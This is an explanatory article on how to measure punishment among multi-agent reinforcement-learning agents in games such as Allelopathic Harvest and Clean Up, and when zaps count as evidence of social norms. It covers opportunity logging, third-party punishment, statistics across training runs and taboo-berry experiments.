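# Punishment of deviations as evidence of norms among reinforcement-learning agents

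## Background: punishment beams, third parties and norms

In several of the simulated worlds that researchers use to study cooperation, software agents can fire a short-range beam at one another. A hit, which researchers call a zap, freezes the target, removes it from the world for a while or takes away some of its points. The agents learn by trial and error when to zap, and they can learn to do it only to clear competitors away from food. Suppose a trained group zaps agents that eat without working more often than agents that work. This could reflect a social norm against idleness, since human groups also uphold their norms by punishing people who break them, or the agents could just be competing for food. Only some zaps convey a group's disapproval of what another agent did, so the word "sanction" is best kept for acts that do.

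### Agents that learn together

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the program to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy. In this line of work, the policy is a neural network that takes in a small color image of the area around the agent. Training aims to increase the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) multiply a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, so a berry 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of a berry now. An ordinary agent of this kind is not told what the beam is for. Using the beam is just another available action, which the agent learns to take in situations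 where it has led to more reward.

The standard formal setting for many such agents is a Markov game. At each step the world is in some state, which includes where every player stands and which berries are ripe. Each player sees part of that state and chooses an action. The players' actions, together with chance, determine the next state, and each player then receives its own reward, which may differ from the others'. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions, so anything from the past that matters has to be part of the state.

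When agents learn together, each has to learn about the others. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) emphasize in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that when one agent changes its policy, the environment changes for all the others. An agent that often gets zapped while doing something will tend to do it less, which changes what the zappers encounter. Small accidents early in training can grow into stable habits, so researchers train the same population several times from fresh random starts. Each complete training is called a run, and two runs with identical settings may produce quite different behavior.

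Many of these worlds contain a social dilemma, which Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, define as a conflict between what is best for the individual and what is best for the group. Each individual gets more by not cooperating, but if too many do this, everyone ends up with less than if all had cooperated. Fishing quotas and taxes are everyday examples. A free rider is someone who consumes what the group's work produces without doing any of the work. Punishment can remove the gain from free riding, but the punisher loses some reward while everybody benefits, so each individual does best if somebody else punishes. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, and it is one reason why punishment among self-interested learners needs explaining.

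### Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a public collection of such worlds from the AI company DeepMind, with a procedure for testing agents in them. The 2021 release had 21 worlds and about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has more than 50 worlds and more than 250 tests.

In its vocabulary, a substrate is the physical part of a world: the map, the objects and the rules by which they behave. A background population is a set of agents that the designers trained beforehand and kept away from the agents under test. A scenario is a substrate with a background population in it. The agents under test, called the focal population, may train in the substrate for any length of time, but they first meet the background population in the scenario, where they do no further learning. This tests whether agents can cope with unfamiliar agents,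 since those that have only met each other may have learned little beyond each other's particular habits.

Focal agents are the majority in a resident scenario and the minority in a visitor scenario, and strangers make up the rest of the group. One visitor scenario puts four focal agents that get more reward from red berries among twelve strangers that habitually plant green ones, and the focal agents do best by planting green too. A resident scenario in the same substrate has fourteen focal agents and two outsiders that plant either red or green. Agapiou and colleagues write that if the residents have established one color and the outsiders plant the other, the residents should sanction the outsiders to restrain them.

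However, the headline score, the focal per-capita return, does not show whether the residents did so. It is the total reward each focal agent collects in an episode, averaged over the focal agents. Zaps affect it only through their consequences, such as lost points and lost eating time. A population could score well without zapping anyone, or because it kept its rivals frozen. The secondary measures that the designers suggest, the background agents' average return and how equally they share it, do not count punishment either. Researchers have to measure punishment separately, which they can do because a substrate emits an event record whenever one player zaps another.

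### Two games with work to do

Allelopathic Harvest has sixteen players on a grid with 348 berry plants, one third each red, green and blue at the start. A player can eat a ripe berry by walking over it, or use a planting beam to change an unripe plant to another color. Half the players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for a green one, the other half get the reverse, and everyone gets 1 for blue.

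The work is to make the field one color. In Agapiou and colleagues' version, an unripe plant ripens at each step with probability 0.000005 × *b*, where *b* is the number of plants of its color on the whole map. When all 348 plants are unripe, an evenly mixed field (*b* = 116) yields about one ripe berry every five steps for sixteen players to share, while a field of one color (*b* = 348) yields about three.

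The same rule explains why this is hard to bring about. In the mixed field, changing one plant's color adds only about 0.02 berries to the group's harvest over an entire episode of 2,000 steps. Such changes add noticeably more only once one color is well ahead. This creates a start-up problem, because the players have to settle on a color first, and half of them will like the choice less. Later, with 300 green plants and the rest divided evenly, turning one more plant green adds nearly three berries to the group's harvest over the next 1,000 steps. This creates a free-rider problem, because the planter's own share is only about a sixth of a berry and it does better by eating while others plant.

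A player takes on the color of the berry it last planted, so others can see some of what it has been doing. Eating may turn it back to a neutral color, grey in the version of Vinitsky and colleagues and white in Melting Pot 2.0. A grey player is therefore usually a free rider. The chance of turning grey after a meal is one minus the share of the field held by the dominant color, which is the color that covers most of the field in that run. The chance is two in three in an evenly mixed field and one in ten in a field that is 90 percent green. Vinitsky and colleagues added this rule because a nearly uniform field has little left to replant, and without the rule the agents learned to recolor berries rapidly to avoid looking like free riders. As a result, a colored player in a well-planted field may have been eating for a long time.

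Clean Up replaces planting with cleaning. In its standard form, seven players collect apples, worth 1 point each, in an orchard beside a river that fills with pollution. The apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and they stop growing past a certain level of pollution. Cleaning means leaving the orchard, so a player earns most in the short run by staying there while others clean. Vinitsky and colleagues use a variant called Clean Up with Start-up Problem, which has two types of pollution. Apples grow faster the more unequal the amounts of the two types are, and a group that cleans both equally is no better off than a group that cleans nothing. So the players have to agree on which type to clean, just as they have to agree on a berry color in the other game. Here too a player takes on the color of the pollution it last cleaned, but it turns grey only when it eats a 21st apple in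 a row.

Allelopathic Harvest and the start-up version of Clean Up share the same beam. It reaches three cells forward and stops at a player it hits. Firing takes up the zapper's action for that step, so it cannot move at the same time. The consequences for the target come in two stages:

- A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark on it. There is no fine.
- A second zap within 50 steps costs the target 10 points, as much as it earns from five berries of its favorite color, and takes it out of the game for 25 steps.

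If no second zap comes within 50 steps, the mark fades. In standard Clean Up, by contrast, a single hit removes the target for 50 steps, so zap counts from the two versions of Clean Up are not comparable.

In all of these games, a frozen or absent player leaves the food it would have eaten to the others. Agapiou and colleagues warn that players can use the beam in Allelopathic Harvest to punish or to compete for berries, and Vinitsky and colleagues give the same warning about both of their games. A zap is instrumental if it benefits the zapper directly, for example by removing a rival for food, and it looks exactly like a sanction on the screen.

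### Victims and third parties

Punishment can come from the agent that the behavior hurt or from a third party. Suppose one agent grabs a berry just as another reaches for it. The second agent would be punishing as a victim if it zapped the first, whereas a bystander that lost nothing would be punishing as a third party. Dasgupta and Musolesi make a similar distinction for agents that play in pairs, where direct punishment targets one's own partner and third-party punishment targets an agent that was interacting with someone else. The distinction is less clear for free riding in Allelopathic Harvest, because an idle player slows ripening for all sixteen players, including whoever zaps it, even if each player's loss is tiny.

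The difference between punishment by victims and punishment by third parties matters because a victim's reaction is ambiguous. Someone who has just lost money to a cheat may retaliate out of anger, regardless of any standard of behavior. A bystander who pays to punish the cheat has no such grievance. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms*, ran laboratory experiments based on this reasoning with students in Zurich.

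In the first experiment, player A received 100 points and could give player B, who had none, anything from 0 to 50 in steps of ten. Player C had 50 points and could spend them on "deduction points", each of which cost C one point and A three. The points were worth real money, the players were anonymous, and each group played only once, so C had nothing to gain from punishing. C stated in advance how much to deduct for each amount A might give. At every amount below an equal split, roughly 60 percent of the 22 players in C's role punished. When A gave nothing, C spent 14 points on average, which took 42 from A. The deductions shrank steadily as the gift grew and came close to zero at 50. Most players in B's role also expected C to punish unequal splits, which suggests that the standard was shared.

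The second experiment used a prisoner's dilemma. Two players had 10 points each and could keep them or give them to the other player, in which case the experimenters tripled them. If both gave, each ended with 30 points, and if both kept, each ended with 10. If only one gave, the giver ended with nothing and the other player with 40. Of the 24 outsiders in C's role, 46 percent punished a player who kept the points while the partner gave, 21 percent punished a player who kept them when the partner did too, and 4 percent punished a giver whose partner also gave. Punishment therefore depended on what both players did, a pattern that a general taste for taking points away from people would not produce.

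In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, third parties punished less than victims did. Victims spent an average of 8.4 points punishing a player who kept their points, while third parties spent 3.1 punishing a player who kept their points when their partner had given. Keeping the points was unprofitable when the victim could punish but still profitable when only a third party could. Carpenter and Matthews observe in *Norm Enforcement* that this may be an artifact of a design with only one third party.

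These results did much to make third-party punishment the sign researchers use to recognize a norm. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, a 2026 paper, credits Fehr and colleagues with formally introducing the concept and establishing it as a core mechanism for maintaining norms. Onlookers also seem to treat third-party punishment as a sign of a norm. In two experiments reported in *The source of punishment matters*, Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020) found that people were more likely to conclude that unfair splits are unusual and unacceptable when they saw a third party punish one than when they saw the victim do it.

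Applying the inference to zaps requires checking its conditions. Player C paid for every deduction and got nothing back. A zapper in Allelopathic Harvest gives up a step and a little waiting time, may gain a berry, and will meet the same fifteen players repeatedly during the episode. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) reports that, among people, cooperation fell when third parties profited from punishing, and that payment changed how participants perceived the norm.

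### Norms and conventions

For interpreting zaps, a norm is a shared classification of behavior as approved or disapproved, upheld by sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues use the term in a similar way, and their agents learn such a classification from the punishments they observe. A convention is a pattern of behavior that people or agents reproduce because it has been done before, whether or not anyone punishes departures from it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) connects the two by calling behavior normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it. Other definitions of a norm exist, and some do not require sanctions.

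Suppose a group in Allelopathic Harvest plants green in episode after episode. If a player that plants red gets zapped no more than the others, planting green is a convention. If players zap the red planter but would have left it alone had it planted green, the group has a norm under the working definition. The field is the same color in both cases, so the evidence for a norm has to come from the zaps.

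## Recording who punishes whom, and who could have

Melting Pot's event record lists the zaps that players land on one another, but not the moments when a player could have zapped another and didn't. These moments matter just as much. If a group often zaps red planters, it may be because those players plant red, or only because they spend a lot of time within reach. The first step in measuring punishment is therefore to recover from the log of play every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, along with what it did.

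### The Markov game with public sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues define such a record by adding sanctions to the Markov game. Here *s* is the state, *a* is the list of all the agents' actions in that state, and *i* and *j* are any two agents. The additions are:

- *J*(*s*), the set of sanctioning opportunities. The ordered pair (*i*, *j*) is in the set if *i* is able to sanction *j* in state *s*. The pair (*j*, *i*) need not be, because *j* may be facing the other way. If nobody can reach anybody, the set is empty.
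- *C*(*s*, *i*, *j*), the context, which is the information *i* has when it decides whether to zap *j*.
- *Z*(*s*, *a*, *i*, *j*), the zap indicator, which equals 1 if *i* zaps *j* and 0 if it does not.

The public record of a step contains one tuple (*i*, *j*, *c*, *z*) for each pair in *J*(*s*), where *c* and *z* are the context and the zap indicator for that pair. Suppose agent 3 has agent 7 within reach, agent 9 has agent 12 within reach, and only agent 9 zaps. The record then contains (3, 7, *c*, 0) and (9, 12, *c*′, 1), where *c* is what agent 3 saw and *c*′ is what agent 9 saw. Every agent receives both tuples at the next step.

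Vinitsky and colleagues call an entry with *z* = 1 a disapproval event and an entry with *z* = 0 an approval event. These labels are assumptions of the model. The researchers point out that not every action that hurts another agent is a sanction, but their model stipulates which events are sanctions and assumes that all the agents know this. In their two games, the sanction is the zap.

### Deciding what counts as an opportunity

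Agents see much further than they can shoot. The standard field of view that Agapiou and colleagues describe extends nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side, covering 120 cells besides the agent's own. The beam in Vinitsky and colleagues' games covers three lanes of three cells. If an analyst counted every visible agent as an opportunity to punish, the record would contain many zeros for agents that could not have hit the target. This could lower all the punishment rates and also distort comparisons between them. For example, if free riders crowd around ripe berries while planters spread out, the false zeros will fall mostly on the planters.

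Vinitsky and colleagues count an opportunity to punish only if another agent is within range and the zapper's beam is ready. After each shot the beam has a cooldown, which lasts four steps in Melting Pot's Allelopathic Harvest. If the log counted cooldown steps as opportunities, an agent that fired whenever it could at a steady supply of targets would appear to use only 20 percent of its opportunities, when it really used all of them. The documentation page *clean up* gives a cooldown of ten steps for a version of Clean Up that uses the PettingZoo programming interface. The same behavior would appear there as about 9 percent, so agents in the two games would seem to differ in how readily they punish. Both this version and the one described in *Allelopathic Harvest Open* give each agent an observation called READY_TO_SHOOT, which an analyst can log directly.

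Checking only range and cooldown still counts some opportunities to punish that did not exist. The beam stops at the first agent it hits, so it cannot reach another agent directly behind that one. A frozen agent cannot fire at anyone, though it can still be a target. Since a second zap brings the 10-point fine, the log should record whether the target was already marked.

Researchers can also choose to record either hits or shots, which can differ because all the agents act at once and a target may step aside just as the zapper fires. The formal indicator is whether *i* zaps *j*, while the appendix of Vinitsky and colleagues' paper labels an opportunity by whether *i* fires at the next step. Targets learn from hits, but shots are better evidence of what the zapper chose to do. The maximum in the same appendix is 1,600 events for sixteen agents over 100 steps, or one per agent per step, although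 the formal definition allows one for each pair. Keeping the pairs separate is better for measurement, because a beam three lanes wide can hit two neighbors when only one of them prompted the shot.

### How much history to keep, and who sees it

In its most general form, the context is everything the zapper has observed and done since the episode began. Vinitsky and colleagues use only the current image because an agent's color already shows what it did recently. They compare this to a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate on its face, so others can infer the theft without having seen it. A short context also needs less data, since single images recur far more often than whole histories.

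The drawback is that the record omits anything that leaves no trace on the screen. One image cannot show that the target zapped the zapper ten steps earlier, or that it has just taken a berry the zapper was approaching. A record can also include a little history and a few selected older events. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark where a newcomer to a simulated community must infer a hidden rule from the sanctions it sees. The newcomer's context holds the last ten steps and a lasting record of the violations it has observed.

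A public record tells every agent about every opportunity to punish and its outcome, as gossip or a shared database might, while a local record covers only those the agent saw or took part in. Public records supply more examples, and they do not require agents to reveal their rewards, which designers may want to keep private. Vinitsky and colleagues tried both kinds in the start-up version of Clean Up. Agents that learned from local records of sanctions did better than ordinary agents but worse than agents with the public record, perhaps because they had fewer examples.

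Local records, however, are closer to what an animal or a person in a crowd can observe. They also make agreement among the agents more informative, because agents that learn from one shared record have an obvious reason to agree. The analyst can log everything in either case.

### Zaps as disapproval and silence as approval

Vinitsky and colleagues explain their coding with the example of car horns. A driver has a sanctioning opportunity whenever another driver is within earshot. Each honk counts as disapproval, and each time step without a honk counts as approval.

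Drivers also honk to warn one another, as Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge. If drivers on some road regularly honked at cars approaching a hidden bend, the record would wrongly show strong disapproval of approaching the bend. Instrumental zaps create the same problem in the games. If agents zapped whoever stood next to a ripe berry so they could eat it themselves, the record would show group disapproval of standing next to berries.

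Vinitsky and colleagues answer that a driver may feel punished by a honk that was only a warning, and that the overall pattern of honking changes how people drive. This is a good reason to count every zap when predicting what agents will learn to avoid. It is a weaker reason when trying to find out what the group disapproves of, because an agent can learn to avoid a place where rivals attack it just as it learns to avoid a forbidden act. Human drivers also share an understanding that a honk is usually a rebuke, which agents that start from random play lack unless training produces it.

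The absence of punishment is even harder to interpret. Suppose a driver follows a speeding car for a minute and honks once. If each one-second step without a honk counts as approval, the record contains one disapproval and 59 approvals, and shorter steps would add more approvals. But the driver may have been distracted during those seconds, or may have hoped that someone else would honk. Agents also have reasons to hold back, since zapping takes time and they can benefit from leaving it to others, which is the second-order free-rider problem.

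An analyst can reduce the dependence on step length by treating each unbroken stretch in which *i* could zap *j* as one encounter and recording whether *i* zapped *j* during it. The encounter's length should also be recorded, because longer encounters offer more chances to zap. Zeros are better labeled "no zap" than "approval", since the agent may have been inattentive. Comparisons between behaviors can still be valid when agents are very inattentive, provided they are equally inattentive to every behavior. The comparisons fail if the reasons for not zapping depend on what the target did, for instance because deviators tend to appear where other agents are busy eating.

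In NormGym, any move that draws no sanction is permitted, because the environment itself issues the sanctions. Whenever an agent makes a move that breaks the hidden rule, a red X appears on the agent for one step, where everyone can see it. Li and colleagues define the sanction as 1 minus an indicator of whether the move is permissible. Punishment doesn't depend on the other agents, so a violation can't go unpunished because they are out of range or prefer to do something else.

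### The who-zaps-whom table

To make the record usable, the analyst replaces the raw image *c* with facts that are comparable across rows. Two are essential: what the target last did, and whether this harmed the agent that could zap it. Here is an invented excerpt from Allelopathic Harvest in a run where green is the dominant color:

| Step | Agent able to zap | Target | What the target last did | Did it harm the agent able to zap? | Zap |
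|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 3 | 7 | planted green | no | 0 |
| 412 | 9 | 12 | planted red | no | 1 |
| 413 | 3 | 7 | planted green | no | 0 |
| 413 | 5 | 12 | planted red | yes | 0 |

Agent 9 has no row at step 413 because its beam is recharging.

The analyst should choose a rule for the harm column before looking at the zaps. If slower ripening counted as harm, a red planter would harm every agent, and none could be a third party. The table uses a narrower rule: a planter harms another agent by planting over a plant of that agent's favorite color within that agent's view. Under this rule, Agent 9 was a third party when it zapped.

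The simulator's log of planting and eating is a more accurate record of the target's last act than the target's color. The color is worth recording too, because it is what the other agents see. If zaps follow the color when it conflicts with the log, the agents are responding to the target's appearance rather than its last act.

The log has to record which trained policy controls each player, because a single aggressive agent can produce most of a group's zaps. Player numbers are not enough to identify that agent. In Agapiou and colleagues' training setup, an agent's player number changes from one episode to the next, and in their tests one trained agent may fill several places in the same episode. The PettingZoo version of Allelopathic Harvest also numbers its players from 0 to 15, while Melting Pot's own numbering starts at 1, so anyone who combines the two without correcting for this will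 attribute every zap to the wrong player.

### Counts and rates

Suppose the full table for this run, again with invented numbers, contains 1,000 chances to zap conformers (agents that last planted green) and 100 chances to zap deviators (agents that last planted red).

| What the target last did | Did it harm the agent able to zap? | Opportunities | Zaps | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planted green | no | 900 | 9 | 1% |
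| planted green | yes | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| planted red | no | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| planted red | yes | 40 | 9 | 22.5% |

Agents zapped deviators at 15 percent of opportunities and conformers at 2 percent. Conformers received more zaps in total, 20 compared with 15, only because they were within reach ten times as often. The rate is therefore the better guide to what an agent risks by deviating, and Vinitsky and colleagues compare likelihoods of this kind for agents of different colors.

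The harm column shows that third parties zapped deviators at 10 percent of opportunities and conformers at 1 percent, so the difference does not depend on victims retaliating. If all 15 zaps at deviators had come from the 40 opportunities with harm, the overall rate would still have been 15 percent, but no third party would have punished a deviator.

Counts of punishments can also mislead when compared over time. If punishment works and agents stop planting red, the number of zaps at red planters falls even if each red planter is as likely to be zapped as before. Punishment rates have to be calculated from the full record rather than from training samples. Vinitsky and colleagues train their agents' classifiers on samples of 32 opportunities with a zap and 1,024 without, so zaps make up about 3 percent of each sample however often the agents really zap.

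### Runs as independent observations

The difference between 15 and 2 percent is 13 percentage points, and a standard formula would give a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6 to 20. But this formula assumes that the 1,100 opportunities are independent. They are not, because many come from the same encounters and all come from the same sixteen agents, whose habits developed from the same early chance events.

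Counting such observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a network simulation that produces a million packet delays in a single run, which is one experimental unit observed a million times. The usual remedy is to summarize each run by one number and calculate the error bar from those numbers. Suppose five runs gave differences of 13, 2, 18, −1 and 8 percentage points (also invented). The mean is 8, and the 95 percent interval, using Student's *t* distribution because there are so few runs, is about −2 to 18. The first run alone looked conclusive, but the interval from all five includes zero, so agents trained this way may not punish deviators more at all. Logging a hundred times as many zaps from the same five runs would do little to narrow the interval.

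If a claim is about a single trained group, the analyst can stop the learning, run many separate episodes and treat each episode as an observation, but the result applies only to that group.

Before averaging across runs, the analyst has to define deviation relative to each run's dominant color. Suppose a second run had the same numbers, but red was dominant and agents punished green planters. Pooling the two runs by literal color would give both red and green planters a punishment rate of about 3 percent. This would hide the targeting in both runs, which is the degree to which agents punish a particular deviation more than conformity when they have equal opportunity to punish either.

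Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 runs and considers 30 comfortable. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that 5 are almost never enough for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed. Vinitsky and colleagues used 20 runs in Allelopathic Harvest and 10 in Clean Up with Start-up Problem, whereas Agapiou and colleagues trained each type of agent 3 times per substrate for their benchmark. Using only three runs can make the confidence interval misleadingly narrow. *CRAX* (2026) compared results from 3 and 20 runs on eight single-agent control tasks, and on two of them the interval was wider with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar results and the other seventeen differed from them.

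An interval around the mean may also mislead. If half the runs produce strong targeting and half produce none, the mean describes none of the groups. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends plotting individual runs and, when the behavior of each agent matters, reporting tolerance intervals, which are meant to cover a stated share of the runs. Some runs may have no punishment rate to report because nobody deviated. Dropping them could remove the groups in which punishment worked best. Melting Pot's resident scenario, where two outsiders may arrive planting the other color, could supply the missing deviations.

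## Checking the measures where the rule is known: the taboo-berry experiments

In a game like Allelopathic Harvest, an analyst may find that agents zap red planters more often than green ones, but has no independent way to find out what rule, if any, the agents follow. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) removed this uncertainty in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* by building the rule into the environment. Their agents forage for berries, and in some conditions one or two kinds are taboo, meaning that other agents earn points by zapping whoever has eaten one. The experimenters know at every step who has broken the taboo, so they can check whether a measure of punishment is accurate.

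### A poison with a delay

Each population has 12 agents with separate neural networks, which start from random weights. Eight of them, chosen at random, play in each episode of 1,000 steps. They move around a world of 33 by 12 cells, see the 15 by 15 cells around them, and eat berries of 24 colors. Each berry is worth 4 points. Berries grow back so quickly that the agents hardly compete for them, so an agent gains little by using the beam to keep a rival away from food.

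The pink berry is poisonous. It gives the usual 4 points, but 100 steps later the agent that ate it starts to get only 1 point for each berry. Nothing on the screen shows that an agent is poisoned. By the time its rewards drop, it has eaten many other berries and may have met several other agents, so it is hard to learn which event caused the drop, a difficulty researchers call a credit assignment problem. The training procedure probably makes this worse, because the networks learn from 100-step stretches of play, and eating the berry and its effect never fall within the same stretch.

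A taboo makes the bad consequence of eating a berry come sooner. An agent that eats a taboo berry immediately changes color on the other agents' screens, but not on its own, and stays marked until another agent zaps it. Because the poison harms only the eater, the agents that zap it were not harmed by the violation, so all punishment for breaking the taboo is third-party punishment.

Köster and colleagues trained populations in three conditions:

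- With no rules, no berry is taboo and no agent ever gets a mark.
- With the important rule, only the poisonous berry is taboo.
- With the silly rule, the poisonous berry is taboo and so is one harmless berry.

A silly rule is one that has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as a dress code. The mark looks the same, and zapping a marked agent earns the same reward, whichever taboo the agent has broken. Each of the two conditions with taboos had 15 populations, and 5 populations with no rules went through the individual tests described below.

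The environment's rules determine what counts as a violation, and the agents do all the punishing. Köster and colleagues compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could publicly declare an act unlawful, but ordinary people had to carry out the punishment.

### When a zap pays

When a zap hits, the target loses 35 points and the zapper loses 20. If the target has a mark, the zapper also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

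| Target of the zap | Zapper | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

If an agent believes that its target is marked with probability *p*, it can expect a hit to earn 15*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 35*p* − 20 points on average. This is positive only if *p* is greater than 4/7, or about 57 percent. Each of the eight players has seven others to aim at, so zapping at random breaks even when exactly four of the seven are marked. If only one is marked, a random hit loses 15 points on average. The real threshold is somewhat higher, because an agent chasing a target is not eating. If a zap takes as long as eating one berry, *p* has to exceed 24/35, or about 69 percent.

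Zapping indiscriminately therefore loses points unless most of the group has broken a taboo. An analyst can use the same arithmetic as a benchmark for a whole population. If its agents hit marked targets *M* times and unmarked targets *U* times, zapping earns them 15*M* − 20*U* points, which is positive only if they hit more than four marked targets for every three unmarked ones. A population that zaps a lot but falls short of this ratio has not learned to choose its targets well.

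In the condition with no rules, an analyst could also compare how often agents get zapped per opportunity when they have recently eaten a pink berry and when they have not. The other agents cannot see any difference between the two groups, so the rates should be about equal. If they are not, something other than a response to eating pink berries is affecting the measure, perhaps because pink-eaters spend more time in crowded places and the log misses some opportunities.

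Punishment is always a net loss for the group. One correct zap lowers the group's total reward by 20 points, about what a poisoned agent loses over seven berries. A taboo can therefore raise that total only if it prevents a good deal of poisoning.

### The order in which agents learn

Köster and colleagues count zaps on marked and unmarked agents separately and plot both counts over training. At the start, the agents act at random and zap many unmarked agents. These misdirected zaps soon become rarer, which quickly raises the group's total reward. They fall fastest in the condition with no rules, where a zap never earns a reward.

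In the two conditions with taboos, hits on marked agents then rise steeply. Köster and colleagues interpret the rise as growing skill at noticing the mark, getting within range, turning the right way and firing. Later, both hits on marked agents and the number of taboo berries eaten decline. So the agents first stop zapping the wrong targets, then get better at zapping the right ones, and only then learn to obey the taboo. This order makes sense, since an agent can learn from punishment to avoid a berry only if eating it is soon followed by a zap. A single count of all zaps would have obscured the sequence, because the early fall in misdirected zaps overlaps with the rise in correct ones.

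The count of taboo berries eaten supports the interpretation that agents were complying more with the taboo. The late decline in correct zaps could, by itself, mean that agents had become less willing to punish. The time agents spend marked also falls steadily, but a zap removes the mark, so faster punishment would shorten that time even if agents broke the taboo as often as before. The rate of zaps per opportunity would have shown more directly whether agents remained willing to punish, since the number of zaps falls anyway when violations become rarer.

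*Altared Environments*, a later study, shows that correct zaps can also decline while violations continue. It applies the zapping reward to a version of Allelopathic Harvest in which red is the approved color. An agent gains 10 points for zapping a player of any other color and loses 10 for zapping a red one. When the rule was hidden and agents could learn the approved color only from these points, the groups turned more than 95 percent of the field red and made fewer incorrect zaps. But they also largely stopped zapping, even though some free riders and planters of other colors remained. When a patch in the middle of the map displayed the approved color, correct zaps kept increasing.

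In that game, hitting a random target also earns a positive reward on average whenever more than half of the possible targets are not red. Before many agents have planted red, an agent can therefore gain reward by zapping everyone it meets, so a high count of "correct" zaps at that stage is not evidence that it can tell the colors apart.

In the taboo-berry world, punishment helped populations learn to avoid poison, as the designers had hoped. Populations with no rules never learned to avoid it, while those in both taboo conditions quickly came to spend less time poisoned. After the initial learning, the populations with taboos also earned more total reward than those with no rules, even counting the reward lost to punishment.

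### What a harmless taboo adds

One might expect the silly rule to be a pure waste, since it makes agents avoid good food and fines them for eating it. Köster and colleagues found that for part of training it made the group richer. They divided training into ten periods of about 100 million steps and compared the total reward of the 15 populations with the silly rule and the 15 with only the important rule. The silly-rule populations earned significantly more in three periods:

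| Period of training | *t*(28) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| fourth | 3.94 | 0.0005 |
| fifth | 3.26 | 0.003 |
| sixth | 2.43 | 0.022 |

The 28 degrees of freedom come from treating each population as one observation. With ten comparisons, a result needs *p* ≤ 0.005 to survive the standard Bonferroni correction, and only the results for the fourth and fifth periods do. So there is good evidence of a benefit in the middle of training, but not of a lasting one.

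Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice. With two forbidden berries, agents at first break taboos more often, so more of them are marked and the group has more chances to learn how to punish. This skill carries over from one taboo to another, since chasing and hitting a marked agent works the same way whatever it ate. To obey the taboos, however, an agent has to learn to recognize each forbidden berry. Once the group punishes reliably, each agent gets quick and consistent feedback about both berries. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one, and they spent less time poisoned.

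If this explanation is right, populations that punish more early on should suffer less poisoning later. With only the important rule, the correlation between punishment in the first fifth of training and time spent poisoned in the second fifth was −0.79 across the 15 populations (*p* = 0.0004). With the silly rule it was −0.39 (*p* = 0.15, approximate 95 percent confidence interval −0.75 to 0.15), which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship in such a small sample. The silly-rule populations all punished a lot early and had little poisoning later, and this narrow spread may have weakened the correlation.

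An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), plotted each population separately. Some populations with only the important rule learned to spare unmarked agents but later relapsed into frequent misdirected zapping, while none with the silly rule did. An analyst who measured targeting only at the end of training could have caught a population during a relapse and concluded that it had never learned to tell marked agents from unmarked ones.

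In the 2020 study, the researchers also varied the environment to see when the silly rule helps most. The size of the benefit depended on the number of players (*F*(4, 58) = 3.14, *p* = 0.02), the number of berry types (*F*(3, 52) = 2.98, *p* = 0.04) and the delay before the poison takes effect (*F*(4, 60) = 4.36, *p* = 0.004). The benefit tended to be larger with more players and a harder learning problem, as the researchers had predicted, but it did not increase steadily. Among the group sizes, it was largest at eight players, the standard setting. This may partly be because the researchers chose which training periods to compare by looking at where the benefit appeared in the standard setting, and groups of other sizes may have benefited at a different time.

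### One agent in an empty room

In the full game, an agent's behavior depends on what the others are doing. An agent might zap often because it is inclined to punish or because its neighbors keep breaking taboos. Köster and colleagues therefore also tested agents individually. They saved each agent's network at 20 evenly spaced points in training and placed each saved agent in a small empty room with one object in front of it. The object was the poisonous berry, the harmless berry that the silly rule forbids, one of four ordinary berries, or a marked player. The agent had 30 steps to eat the berry or zap the player, and it did not learn during the test. The researchers ran each test 20 times and recorded how long the agent took.

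Agents trained in both conditions with taboos learned to avoid the poisonous berry, but agents trained with no rules did not. Agents trained in the silly-rule condition also avoided the harmless taboo berry, and their only reason to do so was that eating it had led to punishment. They avoided the poisonous berry more than agents trained with only the important rule, and they were more likely to zap the marked player.

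These tests solve two of the measurement problems that arise in a crowded world. Every agent gets the same opportunity to zap the marked player, so differences in who is within reach cannot distort the comparison. The room also contains no food, so an agent cannot be zapping the player to get at a berry. But an agent with nothing to eat gives up nothing by zapping, so it may look more eager to punish than it would if food were available.

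A more serious gap in this way of measuring targeting is that the set of objects did not include an unmarked player. An agent that zapped everyone would have scored as well in the marked-player test as one that zapped only violators. The counts from the full game fill this gap by showing that trained agents seldom hit unmarked targets. An analyst who uses the method in another game should test each agent with a conforming player as well as a deviating one. The berry tests already include a similar comparison with ordinary berries, since an agent that avoids those too may just be slow.

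The researchers then recalculated the correlation using the data from the empty room. Populations whose agents were quicker to zap the marked player in the first fifth of training were slower to eat the poisonous berry in the second fifth. The correlation was −0.86 with the important rule (*p* < 0.0001) and −0.46 with the silly rule (*p* = 0.085).

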